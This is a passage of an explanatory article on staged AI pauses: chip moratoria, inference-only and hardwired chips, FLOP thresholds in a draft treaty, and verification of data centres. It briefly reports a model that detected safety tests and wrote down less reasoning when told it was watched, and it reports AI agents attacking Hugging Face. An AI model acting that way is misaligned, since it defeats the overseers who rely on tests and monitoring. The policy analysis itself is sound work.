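# Pausing AI development in stages: chips, algorithms, training scale, and how long a pause would need to last

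## What an AI pause would restrict

An AI pause is a halt to making the most capable AI systems more capable, either for a set time or until stated conditions are met. It applies to systems that nobody has built yet. Rodriguez (2026), a host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, points out that people could go on using ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini as they do today. Businesses could also keep finding new uses for them. Proposals differ on how much research would also have to stop. Pacing is a milder idea, under which the most advanced systems keep improving, but more slowly.

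Most advocates of a pause want time to work on alignment, which means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend. Alignment methods are imperfect, and so are the tests of whether they work. Rodriguez gives the example of Astra, which OpenAI released in 2026. Safety testers found that around half the time, Astra recognised that it was being tested, so its good behaviour in tests is weak evidence that it behaves well elsewhere. When testers told Astra that someone was reading its written reasoning, it wrote down much less of its reasoning. Advocates also want time for governments to set up regulators and liability rules.

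### Training, inference and computing power

Developers train a model by running a program that works through enormous amounts of text and other data, adjusting the model's billions of internal numbers until its outputs improve. Inference is running the finished model, as happens whenever a chatbot answers a question. Training one of the most powerful models uses a huge number of chips for months, while a copy of the finished model runs on a small fraction of that hardware. A pause can therefore restrict training without restricting inference, although developers can still get somewhat better answers from an existing model by letting it reason for longer.

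A frontier model is one at or near the highest general capability yet reached. OpenAI's GPT-4 was a frontier model in March 2023 but is now far behind the best models, so anyone drafting a pause has to decide whether to tie it to a fixed level of capability or to the best models at the time.

The usual measure of a training run is the number of arithmetic operations it takes. One such operation is a FLOP, short for floating-point operation. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, can do roughly 10^15 of them per second in the number formats that developers use for training. Suppose a developer runs 100,000 H100s for 100 days (8.64 million seconds) and gets 40% of their peak speed, the rest going to waiting and moving data around:

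100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 8,640,000 ≈ 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP

FLOP thresholds appeal to policymakers because a developer can calculate how much computation a training run will use before it starts, although nobody can work out in advance how capable the resulting model will be.

### Three inputs that multiply

Developers make frontier AI more capable by getting more and better chips, using more of them for longer in a single training run, and improving their algorithms. This breakdown comes from *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue for a worldwide halt.

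A pause could restrict chip production, which determines how much computing power exists in the world, or the scale of training runs, which is how much computing power a developer uses to train one model. If a government stopped all chip production, companies could still train larger models by pooling the chips they have or moving chips over from inference. If it capped only training runs, factories could keep producing chips and the total stock would grow.

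Algorithms are the methods developers use to turn computing power into capability, and they improve in different ways. FlashAttention reorganises a set of calculations to suit the chip's design, so the same hardware does them faster. Mixture-of-experts changes the model itself so that it uses only some of its internal numbers to process each word. Developers use GRPO later in training, to refine a model that already works.

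The inputs multiply. If a developer doubles its computing power, and its algorithms become three times as efficient (they reach a given capability with a third of the computing power), the result is

2 × 3 = 6

times the effective computing power. With the old algorithms, the developer would have needed six times the hardware to get the same model. Now suppose that a pause holds computing power where it is and leaves research alone. The developer still gets the factor of three. If the pause stops research and leaves the hardware alone, it gets the factor of two. Only a restriction on both brings the gain down to one, meaning no gain at all. Much of the disagreement between the proposals for a pause is about which factor to hold down first and how long the other can run in the meantime.

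Rodriguez compares a cap on computing power to a limit on a car's fuel, which works until engineers build a more efficient engine. Her example is the Chinese company DeepSeek. In early 2025 it released a model that rivalled the best American ones, reportedly after training it with a fraction of the computing power.

The multiplication is a simplification. Researchers find better algorithms partly by testing them on large models, so a cap on training runs should slow research too. The size of the effect is uncertain. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, the blogger Scott Alexander's account of a 2023 debate about pausing, says research would slow "very slightly". A cap that also covered experiments would presumably slow it more.

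### Who controls each input, and who can see it

Very few firms can make advanced AI chips. The main one is TSMC in Taiwan, which depends on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds. Yudkowsky and Soares estimate in their supplement that even a technologically advanced country would probably need more than a decade to replicate the supply chain. A coalition of governments that wanted to stop the production of new chips would therefore have few suppliers to monitor. It would find it much harder to control the chips already sold, which sit in data centres in many countries and will keep working.

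The companies that own or rent the biggest data centres, and the governments of the countries where those data centres stand, control large training runs. These sites are hard to hide. According to *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, the largest hold hundreds of thousands of AI chips, each drawing about as much power as an average American home, so one site uses as much electricity as a small city. Satellites can detect the buildings, their heat and their transmission lines. Putting a data centre inside a mountain would do little to hide it. The Cheyenne Mountain Complex, an American military bunker, has diesel generators that could probably power around 10,000 advanced chips. Running those chips continuously would take about one tank truck of fuel a day, and running 200,000 would take about twenty.

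Yudkowsky and Soares call their ideas a first draft, but the physical argument is strong when it comes to finding the buildings. Knowing what happens inside is harder, because the same chips do both training and inference, and satellite images can't show which one is happening. Inspectors would need to go in and take measurements. The argument also assumes that training a frontier model takes more than 100,000 chips. Better algorithms reduce that number, and smaller sites are easier to miss.

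Algorithms are ideas recorded in papers and code and carried in people's heads, so researchers take them along when they change jobs. According to the supplement, the number of people with the skills to improve algorithms is in the hundreds or low thousands, judging by the staff of the top AI companies, though a conservative count could be far higher because the world has tens of millions of software engineers. Governments could ban publishing certain research or running certain experiments, or could require an export licence for sharing the research. Scientists could also agree to hold back, as biologists did in 1975, when the Asilomar conference led to a voluntary ban on some experiments with recombinant DNA. Either approach would probably deter most researchers, who don't want to break the law or lose their colleagues' respect, but neither would give inspectors anything physical to check.

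The head count is also going out of date. It rests on the premise, reasonable in 2025, that algorithmic progress depends on human skill and effort. By OpenAI's account, which Rodriguez cites, its AI agents now do about three days of work for every day its human researchers work. If agents do a growing share of the research, a rule aimed at a few thousand people will cover less of it, and anyone who wants to slow algorithmic progress will have to look at what companies run on their chips.

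### The 2023 open letter

The best-known request for a pause is the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter dated 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. The letter called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, publicly and verifiably, with every key developer taking part. If the companies could not arrange this quickly, it asked governments to impose a moratorium. During the pause, labs and independent experts would write shared safety protocols for outside auditors to enforce, strict enough that any system following them would be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Policymakers would work on new regulators, the tracking of large pools of computing power, and liability for harm.

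Critics pointed out that "more powerful than GPT-4" is not a measurement. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023) replied that most researchers regarded the total computation in a training run as a good proxy for a system's power, so a pause could apply to runs above some threshold. It added that the institute was not asking for a halt to AI research in general or to products already on the market. The letter would therefore have restricted only training scale, one of the three inputs. TSMC would have kept making chips, and researchers would have kept improving algorithms on models up to the size of GPT-4.

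Institute staff wrote the letter in consultation with outside experts, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Bengio signed it, as did Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and the institute's site now lists 31,810 signatures. The early list was unreliable because the letter leaked before its planned release and some people maliciously added other people's names. Most heads of the companies best placed to pause did not sign. According to The Indian Express, neither Sam Altman of OpenAI nor Dario Amodei of Anthropic did. AI ethics researchers, including Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and Margaret Mitchell, objected that the letter focused on hypothetical future threats and left out current misuse of AI.

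The companies did not pause. Six months later, Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023) described work continuing at speed and a public that had grown more uneasy about it. After a year, the institute's *The Pause Letter* (Aguirre, 2024) concluded that companies had if anything sped up. It cited more action by governments: President Biden had ordered developers to share safety test results, 28 countries had signed a declaration on AI safety at a summit in Britain, and the European Parliament had passed the AI Act. It is hard to say how much of this the letter caused, and President Trump repealed Biden's order on the first day of his second term, as the Los Angeles Times' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump's calls* (2026) recounts. In 2025 the institute called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, with no time limit. The prohibition would stay in force until there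 was broad scientific consensus that the work could proceed safely and strong public support for it. The call has 134,015 signatures.

Even people who feared AI doubted from the start that six months was the right length for a pause. In the 2023 debate that Alexander describes, all the participants thought AI was dangerous and many had signed the letter, but the organisers could not find anyone to argue for a plain six-month pause. Most people expected the companies to need more than six months to prepare for their next big training run anyway, so the pause might have delayed nothing. Chips would have kept improving in the meantime, which could have let developers jump ahead once the pause ended. Any developer that ignored the pause would have gained on those that observed it. The one clear benefit was six more months of alignment research, but those months would have been more useful later,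 when researchers had more advanced models to study.

When asked what it expected to achieve in half a year, the institute admitted that the governance measures would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months" and hoped that the pause would channel political will towards them. When asked whether other countries would catch up, it answered that six months was not long enough for that. Both answers are plausible, but together they come close to conceding the critics' point that a pause short enough for the leading developers to keep their lead is probably too short to achieve much.

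Another reason a pause "made little sense" in 2023, according to Amodei (2026) in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, is that nobody knew what to do with the extra time. Models then could not act coherently as agents or deceive anyone to a significant degree, and he likens studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Amodei heads a company that did not pause, so he has an interest in that conclusion. His argument also does not address the half of the letter about regulators and liability, since that work could have begun regardless of what models existed. But he now thinks that even an extra year or two spent on alignment before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. That is two to four times the six-month minimum the letter asked for.

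### The position in December 2026

Several leaders of the top AI companies now say that development should slow down, but neither Washington nor Beijing has required it. Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all backed Amodei's September essay, and OpenAI and Anthropic have each briefly delayed some of their own training. None of this amounts to support for a pause. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" and proposes legislation to limit the pace. In late September Trump presided over the signing of a voluntary safety pact, 308 words long by the Los Angeles Times' count. In November he declared that the United States opposed anything that would "control or stifle" superintelligence, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. A few members of Congress want much more, including Representative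 Yassamin Ansari, who has called for an urgent pause. In China, Gao Wen, who sits on the national strategic advisory committee on AI, responded to the American executives that "Development is paramount", according to The Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*. He would restrict only systems that could exceed their original design limits or rewrite their own goals. After their September summit, the two governments announced a dialogue on AI risks and a mechanism for notifying each other of incidents, but it is unclear whether either is working yet.

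## Stopping chip production first

In October 2023, a commenter in an online discussion of AI risk described the best pause they could imagine. Governments would first prevent progress in AI hardware and halt production of the H100, then Nvidia's leading chip. Next they would stop algorithmic progress, and after that they would stop scaling, which means training models with more computing power and correspondingly more data. The world would then invest heavily in long-term safety research and maintain the pause for an initial 20 years. The commenter said this would require heavy international coordination.

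The Future of Life Institute's open letter, seven months earlier, had asked only for the last of these restrictions. The reason to start with chips instead is that if factories keep producing them during a ban on large training runs, developers will have far more hardware when the ban ends than when it began. This creates an overhang, which is capability that developers could gain quickly once a restriction ends because chips or algorithms improved while it was in force. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) includes this effect in a mathematical model of a pause. Extra chips also make cheating faster. According to *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which models a pause between rival countries, a country that secretly resumes development reaches the frozen frontier sooner if computing power grew during the pause.

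Better algorithms also accumulate, since nobody can unlearn a method. But governments would find research harder to stop than chip factories, and researchers need chips for their experiments, so halting chip production should already slow them somewhat. Limits on training scale come last because a company that is free to train as large a model as its chips allow has little reason to leave capability unused. By the time those limits take effect, the best models are close to what existing hardware and methods can produce, so developers have less to gain from rushing to scale up later.

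The drawback is that companies keep training larger models through the first two stages, so the pause freezes AI at a more capable level than an immediate stop would. In 2023, when GPT-4 was the best model, many people who worried about AI could accept that. Anyone who thinks the models of 2026 are already close to dangerous will find it harder to accept.

The commenter doubted that governments would do any of this. Slowing hardware seemed clearly good if it took little effort, but it seemed extremely hard to achieve. The commenter recommended pressing AI companies to adopt good responsible scaling policies, in which a company says in advance what dangerous capabilities would oblige it to add safeguards or stop. Companies would work out the difficult later parts of these policies early, without relying on science that hasn't been done yet, and people worried about AI takeover would help build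 the safeguards. Meanwhile, others would push for strong government action in the United States. The commenter thought, without much conviction, that campaigning for a pause on scaling alone would probably do more harm than good at that point.

### Christiano and Karnofsky on partial pauses

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had earlier worked at OpenAI, wrote in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (2023) that he believed a global, lasting and well-enforced pause would significantly reduce the risk of catastrophe. The pause he described included a moratorium on developing and producing some kinds of computing hardware. He was much less sure about a pause on large training runs in the West that left new hardware alone, because developers might catch up faster later, with more chips, and AI development might move to countries with laxer rules. A moratorium on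 chips would help with both problems, because developers everywhere, including those in the laxer countries, would have no new chips to buy.

Christiano thought Western governments should act without waiting for a global deal. They could require developers to put better protections in place before training larger models, which could in practice stop development for a while, or they could limit how fast the effective computing power behind frontier models grows.

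Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, wanted to restrict all three inputs together. In *We're Not Ready*, Karnofsky (2023) wrote that if everyone shared his views, a global pause would cover general improvements in AI capability, including scaling. It would also cover building more of the hardware most useful for large training runs, and algorithmic work that could contribute significantly to more capable AI. Developers could resume once it was clear how to go somewhat further with negligible risk of catastrophe, then pause again. He thought the whole process might take decades. Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president and disclosed a financial interest in Anthropic and OpenAI, although the pause he describes would stop both companies' main work.

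The order of the three restrictions matters when governments can impose only some of them, or must impose them years apart. If governments could impose all three on the same day and enforce them equally well, neither chips nor methods would improve, so the order would not matter. In one of Karnofsky's bad scenarios, governments temporarily ban large training runs while chips, algorithms and post-training methods (ways of improving a model that already exists) keep advancing. When the ban ends, progress is much faster than it would otherwise have been, and the international race is more intense.

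Still, he thought an American law capping training runs at about the scale of the best existing models would probably be good, even if it did nothing about chips or algorithms. He assumed the law would have broad public support and be meant to last until scientists could put a convincing bound on the risk. He thought such a law would send other countries a strong signal and might lead to restrictions on chips and algorithms too. But he thought an unevenly enforced executive order that the next president would probably cancel would be bad. He had little confidence in either judgement. If he is right, governments that can't restrict chips first might still do well to restrict training, as long as the restriction is likely to last.

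### A moratorium on chip production

A later paper, *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025), compares several plans for a halt. One is a worldwide moratorium on producing new AI chips, perhaps with no other restrictions. All three researchers work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded.

The proposal to stop chip production first starts from the possibility that nobody has yet built enough hardware for dangerous AI. Its proponents cited forecasts at the time that the world's AI computing power would grow tenfold in two years and a hundredfold by 2030, and they expected near-term progress to depend on that growth. Chip factories are expensive, large and fragile, and only dozens are highly advanced. A rival government would only have to establish that the factories had stopped making advanced chips,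 rather than work out what software a data centre was running. The proponents suggest that, as a last resort, one country might even impose the moratorium without agreement from the others.

They also rate how ready the necessary techniques are, and see no technological hurdle to watching for new chip factories being built or to verifiably shutting a factory down. Satellite images and electricity monitoring could confirm a shutdown. Inspecting a working factory to make sure it produces only permitted chips would take significant effort, as would restricting its equipment and materials.

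Barnett and colleagues write that governing existing chips and restricting algorithmic research would help but "may not be necessary to delay dangerous AI by decades". This depends on acting early, which is difficult because, by their figure, the stock of chips grows tenfold every two years. At that rate, it grows about fivefold in the 17 months between July 2025, when they presented the paper, and December 2026.

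Algorithms are a bigger problem for the claim. Suppose they only doubled in efficiency each year. After 20 years the same chips would provide

2^20 ≈ 1,000,000

times as much effective computing power. For a chip moratorium alone to hold for that long, dangerous AI would have to need around a million times what the existing chips could supply with today's methods, or algorithmic progress would have to slow dramatically. The second is possible, because researchers would have a fixed supply of chips for experiments, but it seems optimistic to count on 20 years from this measure alone. A delay of several years looks much easier to defend.

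### The hardwired pause

A full stop to AI chip production would also be very expensive. In early October 2026, more than two dozen researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and other universities published a working paper on a "hardwired pause", in which factories would keep producing AI chips but switch to a different kind. The science magazine Nautilus interviewed two of them, the statistician William Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday. Fithian, Holliday and the economist Barry Eichengreen also summarised the plan for newspaper readers, in Spanish in *Cómo podría funcionar una pausa en el desarrollo de la IA* and in English in Mint.

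Under the plan, the United States and China would agree, ideally with other states, to stop making chips that can train frontier models. Factories would instead make inference-only chips, which run finished models well but are impractical for training new ones. As the new chips became available, owners would retire the old ones so that nobody could use them to restart the race. Holliday speaks of about ten years, while the newspaper article allows for a decade or more, depending partly on how fast training becomes more efficient.

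The plan shares only its first step with the order the 2023 commenter preferred. Training of new frontier models would stop at once, without waiting for restrictions on algorithms, and the hardware change would make the stop harder to reverse. A company or government that wanted to resume would need new training-capable chips, which it could not get quickly because the factories would be making something else.

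### What an inference-only chip lacks

An AI model consists of layers, each with its own weights, the internal numbers that training adjusts. To run the model, a chip takes the numbers x that arrive at a layer, multiplies them by the layer's weights W and passes on the result:

y = Wx

The real calculation has other steps, but this multiplication is most of the work. Training begins in the same way. The chip then measures the error L in the final output and works backwards through the layers to find out how much each input and each weight contributed to it:

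∂L/∂x = Wᵀ(∂L/∂y)

∂L/∂W = (∂L/∂y)xᵀ

Finally it changes every weight a little in the direction that reduces the error, with η setting the size of the step:

W ← W − η(∂L/∂W)

The backward calculations take about twice as much arithmetic as the forward one. The chip must also store the values of x from the forward pass or calculate them again. As Stratechery's *The Inference Shift* explains, every chip in a training run must share its results with all the others before the next step can begin, so developers connect tens of thousands of them into one system, far more than it takes to answer a user's question.

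Holliday told Nautilus that an inference-only chip restricts certain operations needed for training and specialises in those needed for inference. A designer could restrict the backward calculations, the updating of weights or the fast connections between chips. But the backward calculations are matrix multiplications, like those in inference, so a chip flexible enough to run any model can probably do them too, if somebody writes the software.

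Some inference chips can be adapted for training. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites a blogger who did this in 2023 with Inferentia, a chip Amazon sells for inference. Ordering more of today's inference chips would therefore not be enough. Designers would have to make new ones deliberately bad at training, and well-funded engineers would look for ways around the limits. The paper rates the feasibility of inference-only chips as medium and estimates that they would take one to four years. It adds that some existing designs may already be unsuitable enough for training, for instance because they carry out operations in an inflexible order.

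The most restrictive design builds a model's weights into the chip. AI Central's *Hardwired* describes one such chip, the HC1, from the Toronto start-up Taalas. The physical layout of its transistors stores the 8 billion weights of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, so the chip can't update those weights or run a different model. In exchange, it produces about 17,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) per second for each user, 74 times as many as Nvidia's H200, and it draws about 200 watts.

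Size is a limitation. One HC1 holds 8 billion weights, so a model with a trillion would need

1,000 ÷ 8 = 125

chips at the same density. That is a lot of silicon for one copy of a model, though a newer manufacturing process would reduce the number. The HC1 also has a small amount of ordinary memory for adapters, extra sets of numbers that modify the model's behaviour without changing the etched weights. Adapters would be useful during a pause, because an owner could not otherwise correct a flaw in the model without replacing the chip. They would also let users change an approved model after its approval, so regulators would need rules for them.

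Chinese engineers are interested in chips with a built-in model for reasons unrelated to a pause. *Hardwired-Neurons Language Processing Units as General-Purpose Cognitive Substrates* (2025), by a group that includes researchers from the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the chipmaker Cambricon, proposes such a chip to save energy. If the United States asked China to adopt this technology, it would be one that researchers in China were also developing.

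A less rigid alternative is a chip that works only with a licence. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes spreading thousands of small security circuits through a chip, so that disabling a few would not unlock it. It suggests that later versions could limit a licence to particular weights or approved workloads, and could require several independent bodies to consent. Such a chip could switch to another approved model without being remanufactured, but its security would depend on the circuits withstanding attack for years.

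Any of these designs would be a big change for the industry, because most leading AI chips now handle both training and inference. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) lists both uses for the newest Google chip it compares and for the last two generations of Amazon's Trainium. Groq, Qualcomm and others make dedicated inference chips, but a ban on chips that can be used for training would cover most of what the big data centres buy.

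### The supply chain

Stopping production of those chips would mean controlling a handful of companies. ASML's lithography machines use extreme ultraviolet light to print circuits onto silicon. Each machine travels in containers on 20 trucks and three cargo planes, according to Eichengreen and colleagues, so it would be hard to deliver one secretly. ASML depends on a single German company, Zeiss, for mirrors. High-purity quartz comes from a few places, and only a few countries refine rare earths.

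*What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?* points out that some steps in chip production can be done by only one company, and that most of these companies are in countries traditionally allied with the United States. China has tried hard to build the whole supply chain at home. Fithian thinks it has come closer than anyone else but is still some way off, since it can build only the second-best type of lithography machine, and even that requires foreign components. But China dominates rare earth refining, so it also has something to withhold.

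TSMC earned 74% of its 2025 wafer revenue from advanced processes, those of 7 nanometres and below, according to *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026). Samsung also makes advanced processors, and Intel is trying to win more outside customers. AI processors also need high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit next to the processor and feed it data quickly. The three major suppliers of this memory are SK hynix, Samsung and Micron. A manufacturer then joins the processor and its memory into a single unit in a step called advanced packaging.

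A government trying to stop AI chip production may do better to restrict memory and packaging than processor manufacturing. In 2025 the four largest designers of AI chips (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used about 90% of the world's high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, but only about 12% of its advanced processor production, according to figures in *Measured from the feed* (2026). Restricting high-bandwidth memory would therefore affect little besides AI, whereas closing the most advanced processor factories would mostly stop production of chips for phones, computers and other products.

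Such a restriction would also fit the hardwired pause unusually well, because the HC1 needs neither high-bandwidth memory nor advanced packaging. Governments could cut off both and still let manufacturers produce chips with built-in models. The restriction would cover the main AI products of Nvidia, Google and Amazon. It would miss Cerebras's enormous chip, which can train models using memory on the chip itself, so officials would still have to inspect designs.

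Governments can't assume that the supply chain will stay this concentrated. *The Closing Window* (2026), a study of how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, mentions a speculative manufacturing method that would not need giant factories. For now, according to the study, new chips are considerably easier to track than those that companies have already sold.

### Governing the old chips in the meantime

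The new chips would not arrive for years. Hardware is slow to design and manufacture, and new AI chips take even longer to replace older ones, as the designers of the embedded off-switch acknowledge. Until then, the world would run nearly all its inference on chips that can also train models, so governments would have to let companies keep using those chips while stopping them from training frontier models.

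Fithian's first step is to find and register the vast majority of these chips. He expects good records because the chips are expensive business equipment. Manufacturers and sellers keep accounts, and owners who want the tax deductions have to report what they bought. The second step is to check that nobody is training on the registered chips, or to set them up so that training is difficult. He concedes that the tools for this are still in development and will need time to become reliable.

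A cruder rule could apply sooner. *How to pace the US frontier*, from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, suggests that a government could require AI companies to spend all their computing power on inference for outside customers, as a stopgap until better rules allow training to resume. The hardwired pause would need this rule, or something like it, until the new chips were ready.

Some training-capable chips would remain in use even after that. Eichengreen and his co-authors propose scientific preserves, internationally governed facilities where researchers could use such chips for declared and transparent work. The preserves would reduce the pause's harm to science and could give alignment researchers somewhere to run experiments that involve training. The risk is that a preserve big enough for useful experiments on large models would also be a good place to develop better training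 methods, and participants would take that knowledge home. The governments running a preserve would have to decide which experiments to allow and who could see the results.

### The economic case

In a comment on *We're Not Ready*, one reader objected that a hardware pause of more than ten years would effectively dismantle Nvidia and seriously damage TSMC. The reader expected huge job losses and a large fall in the stock market, and doubted that the public would support the pause. Another commenter replied that the damage would depend on the details. If governments stopped hardware improvements but required new chips with built-in monitoring, the existing companies might develop those chips and keep their lead, much as carmakers have had to switch to electric vehicles.

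The proposal for a hardwired pause develops that reply further. Factories would still have orders, businesses could keep finding uses for existing models, and inference might become much cheaper. Chips with a built-in model are a poor investment today because the model is soon outdated. If nobody could train a better one for ten years, a buyer could expect to use the chip for much longer.

This makes the plan more affordable than a complete moratorium, but it could still harm the industry. Nvidia's most profitable products would be illegal to make. AI companies have raised money on the expectation of much better models, and their investors would lose that prospect. Nobody knows how much inference customers would buy if the models stopped improving.

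The companies that owned the approved models could make large profits, because no competitor could train a better one. Eichengreen and colleagues warn that these companies could become privileged monopolists and say that regulators would have to stop them from exploiting their position. The companies would also have a commercial reason to want the pause to continue, even if it was no longer needed.

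Holliday thinks political will may be the hardest part, but that this could change within months if AI causes enough disruption, such as cyberattacks that cripple critical infrastructure.

### Do the existing chips already suffice?

The 2025 moratorium rested on the possibility that the hardware for dangerous AI did not yet exist. By Fithian's estimate, OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra over four to six months on more than 100,000 chips at its Stargate site in Texas. Larger clusters are already running. Amazon's Project Rainier has roughly 500,000 Trainium2 chips, which Anthropic uses both to train Claude and to serve it to customers, and each can do 6.67 × 10^14 operations per second. At 40% of peak speed for 100 days, the cluster could provide

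500,000 × 6.67 × 10^14 × 0.4 × 8,640,000 ≈ 1.2 × 10^27 FLOP

which is more than three times the 100,000-chip run in the earlier example. A developer could get more by training for longer or linking several sites. If every factory stopped tomorrow, the leading companies could still train models well beyond today's.

Whether those models would be dangerous is a matter of judgement, but there is now more evidence against the 2025 premise. AI agents attacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July 2026, and according to Nautilus, this was one of the incidents that led AI insiders to raise the alarm in September. Karnofsky warned in 2023 that a modest increase in scale or better post-training methods might be enough to produce models that pose catastrophic risks. Stopping chip production would not keep developers from building such models, but it would limit how much further they could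 go.

The hardwired pause proposal largely accepts this, so it would also stop frontier training on existing chips, and it warns that countries might not sustain a pause without a sufficiently comprehensive census of those chips. It argues that training a small model on one computer may be impossible to catch, but going significantly beyond the current frontier would take hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years, and the owner would have to pass that work off as ordinary inference. Most of the worry would be about the United States, since China as a whole has less hardware than OpenAI, according to Fithian.

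### Inference as an input to research

The hardwired pause would leave inference largely unrestricted, and inference is no longer separate from AI research. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, argues that the consequences of using more inference depend on whether developers use it to serve customers or as part of a more complex internal training programme. In one common training method, a model produces many attempts at a problem, a program scores them, and the developer adjusts the model's weights to make the successful attempts more likely. Producing the attempts is inference, and it can use much of the computing power.

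A chip with built-in weights would be of limited use for this method, which needs fresh attempts from the model as it changes. The chip can run only the approved model, perhaps with an adapter. A developer could still generate a great deal of text with the approved model and use it to train another model on hidden training-capable chips, which would then need to supply less computing power. Flexible inference chips that could load any weights would make this much easier, so limiting the chips to approved models matters nearly as much as making them bad at training.

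AI systems can also do the research themselves, and when that research produces more capable AI systems, the process is called recursive self-improvement. Holliday says the new chips would prevent this from happening through the training of new models, because no model could train its successor on them. That is right, but thousands of copies of an approved model could still look for better algorithms, write code and design experiments. Without chips that can train models, they could not test most of their ideas at scale, which would slow them down a great deal. They could still work on theory, run experiments on small models, and find better ways to use existing models through tools and longer reasoning.

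One possible response is to restrict what the approved models will do. Barnett and colleagues suggest that developers could write a ban on accelerating AI research into the specifications for their models' behaviour, and they see no technological obstacle to this. Etching the weights into a chip would make the ban harder to train away, but it would not make the model reliable at recognising AI research, much of which looks like ordinary programming or mathematics. A ban strict enough to catch all of it would also hinder alignment research.

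## A treaty that halts training and research together

In November 2025, the three Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) researchers who had compared plans for a halt that summer published a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), with their colleague Brian Abeyta. It proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition of states that bans large training runs and research into better AI methods at the same time. Chip factories would keep running, and people could keep using existing models.

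Superintelligence here means AI substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task. For legal purposes, the draft defines it as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody knows how much further progress would produce such a system, so the draft's fifteen articles are meant to stop AI development well short of it. The numbers in the draft are its authors' best guesses and would need more study.

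### Why the authors reject weaker plans

By the authors' account, many experts think there is around a 10% chance that advanced AI will cause human extinction. The authors believe developers are not on track to solve alignment in time. They also point out that governments already take strict measures against far smaller risks, such as those in the nuclear industry. They therefore ask what it would take to prevent superintelligence.

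If the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months, by one estimate. If both countries paused but did nothing about the rest of the world, someone else would probably catch up within a couple of years, so the coalition has to enforce the ban everywhere.

The draft treaty would stop large training runs as soon as it took effect, because no one can reliably say in advance which run will produce a dangerous model. Under a chips-first plan, companies would keep training larger models in the meantime, and any of these might turn out to be too dangerous. Once such a model exists, governments have to control who runs it as well as who trains its successors. During the delay, more chips would also spread to more places, and states may start building secret data centres.

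The authors don't think the world can rely on better defences either. Engineers might eventually protect all critical computer systems from AI attacks, but attackers would probably have capable AI first, and some weapons, perhaps biological ones, may always be easier to use than to defend against. Others hope that AI systems could do the alignment research during a short pause. The authors reply that early systems may be too weak for the hardest problems, and that stronger ones would be more dangerous to rely on.

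This is a good argument against the claim that a weaker plan would reliably prevent superintelligence. It is less persuasive to someone who only wants to lower the risk, since the paper accepts that even a five-year pause might lower it substantially.

### The limits on training

The draft has separate limits for training new models and for post-training old ones. The authors work out how long a run would take by assuming a number format in which an H100 does about 2 × 10^15 operations per second, twice the rate in the earlier example, and that developers get half of the peak speed. Sixteen H100s then provide

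16 × 2 × 10^15 × 0.5 = 1.6 × 10^16 FLOP per second

and need about two years to reach 10^24 FLOP.

| Training computation | Rule above this level | Time on 16 H100s | Time on 100,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP | Approval and monitoring | 7.3 days | 100 seconds |
| 10^23 FLOP | Ban on post-training of existing models | 73 days | 17 minutes |
| 10^24 FLOP | Ban on all training | 2 years | 2.8 hours |

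These limits are far below the compute used to train frontier models. DeepSeek trained its V3 model with about 3 × 10^24 FLOP and R1 with about 4 × 10^24, and OpenAI used about 5 × 10^24 for gpt-oss-120B, a model whose weights anyone can download. All three would be illegal to train from scratch. GPT-4 took more than 10^25 FLOP, and the run of 3.5 × 10^26 in the earlier example would be 350 times the limit. According to MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*, a run at the limit would cost around a million dollars.

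Models trained before the agreement stay legal, however large they are. Governments have little choice about many of them, because the weights are already on the internet and can't be recalled. Governments can still stop developers from improving those models with a lot of extra training, which is the purpose of the 10^23 limit.

Training runs below 10^22 FLOP need no permission. To train a model with between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a developer must first send its code, its data and an estimate of the computation to the agreement's technical body. An American and a Chinese inspector, both on-site, must then approve the run in writing. The developer may use only techniques on an approved list, so if inspectors find one that isn't listed, they have evidence of illegal research. Officials can ask for copies of the partly trained model and pause the run if the model shows worrying abilities. They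 can also make exceptions for uses such as self-driving vehicles, medical technology and safety tests, and some of these runs could exceed 10^24 FLOP under supervision.

MIRI admits that its thresholds are a gamble. The agreement would fail if somebody could train a superintelligence with 10^24 FLOP using the methods available when the agreement began, or with 10^22 FLOP using methods discovered illegally afterwards. MIRI compares this to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, when it is sensible to brake hard. It also expected the agreement to take one or two years to come into force, and left some room for better methods to make training runs of a given size more powerful in that time.

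### Sixteen chips, and factories that keep running

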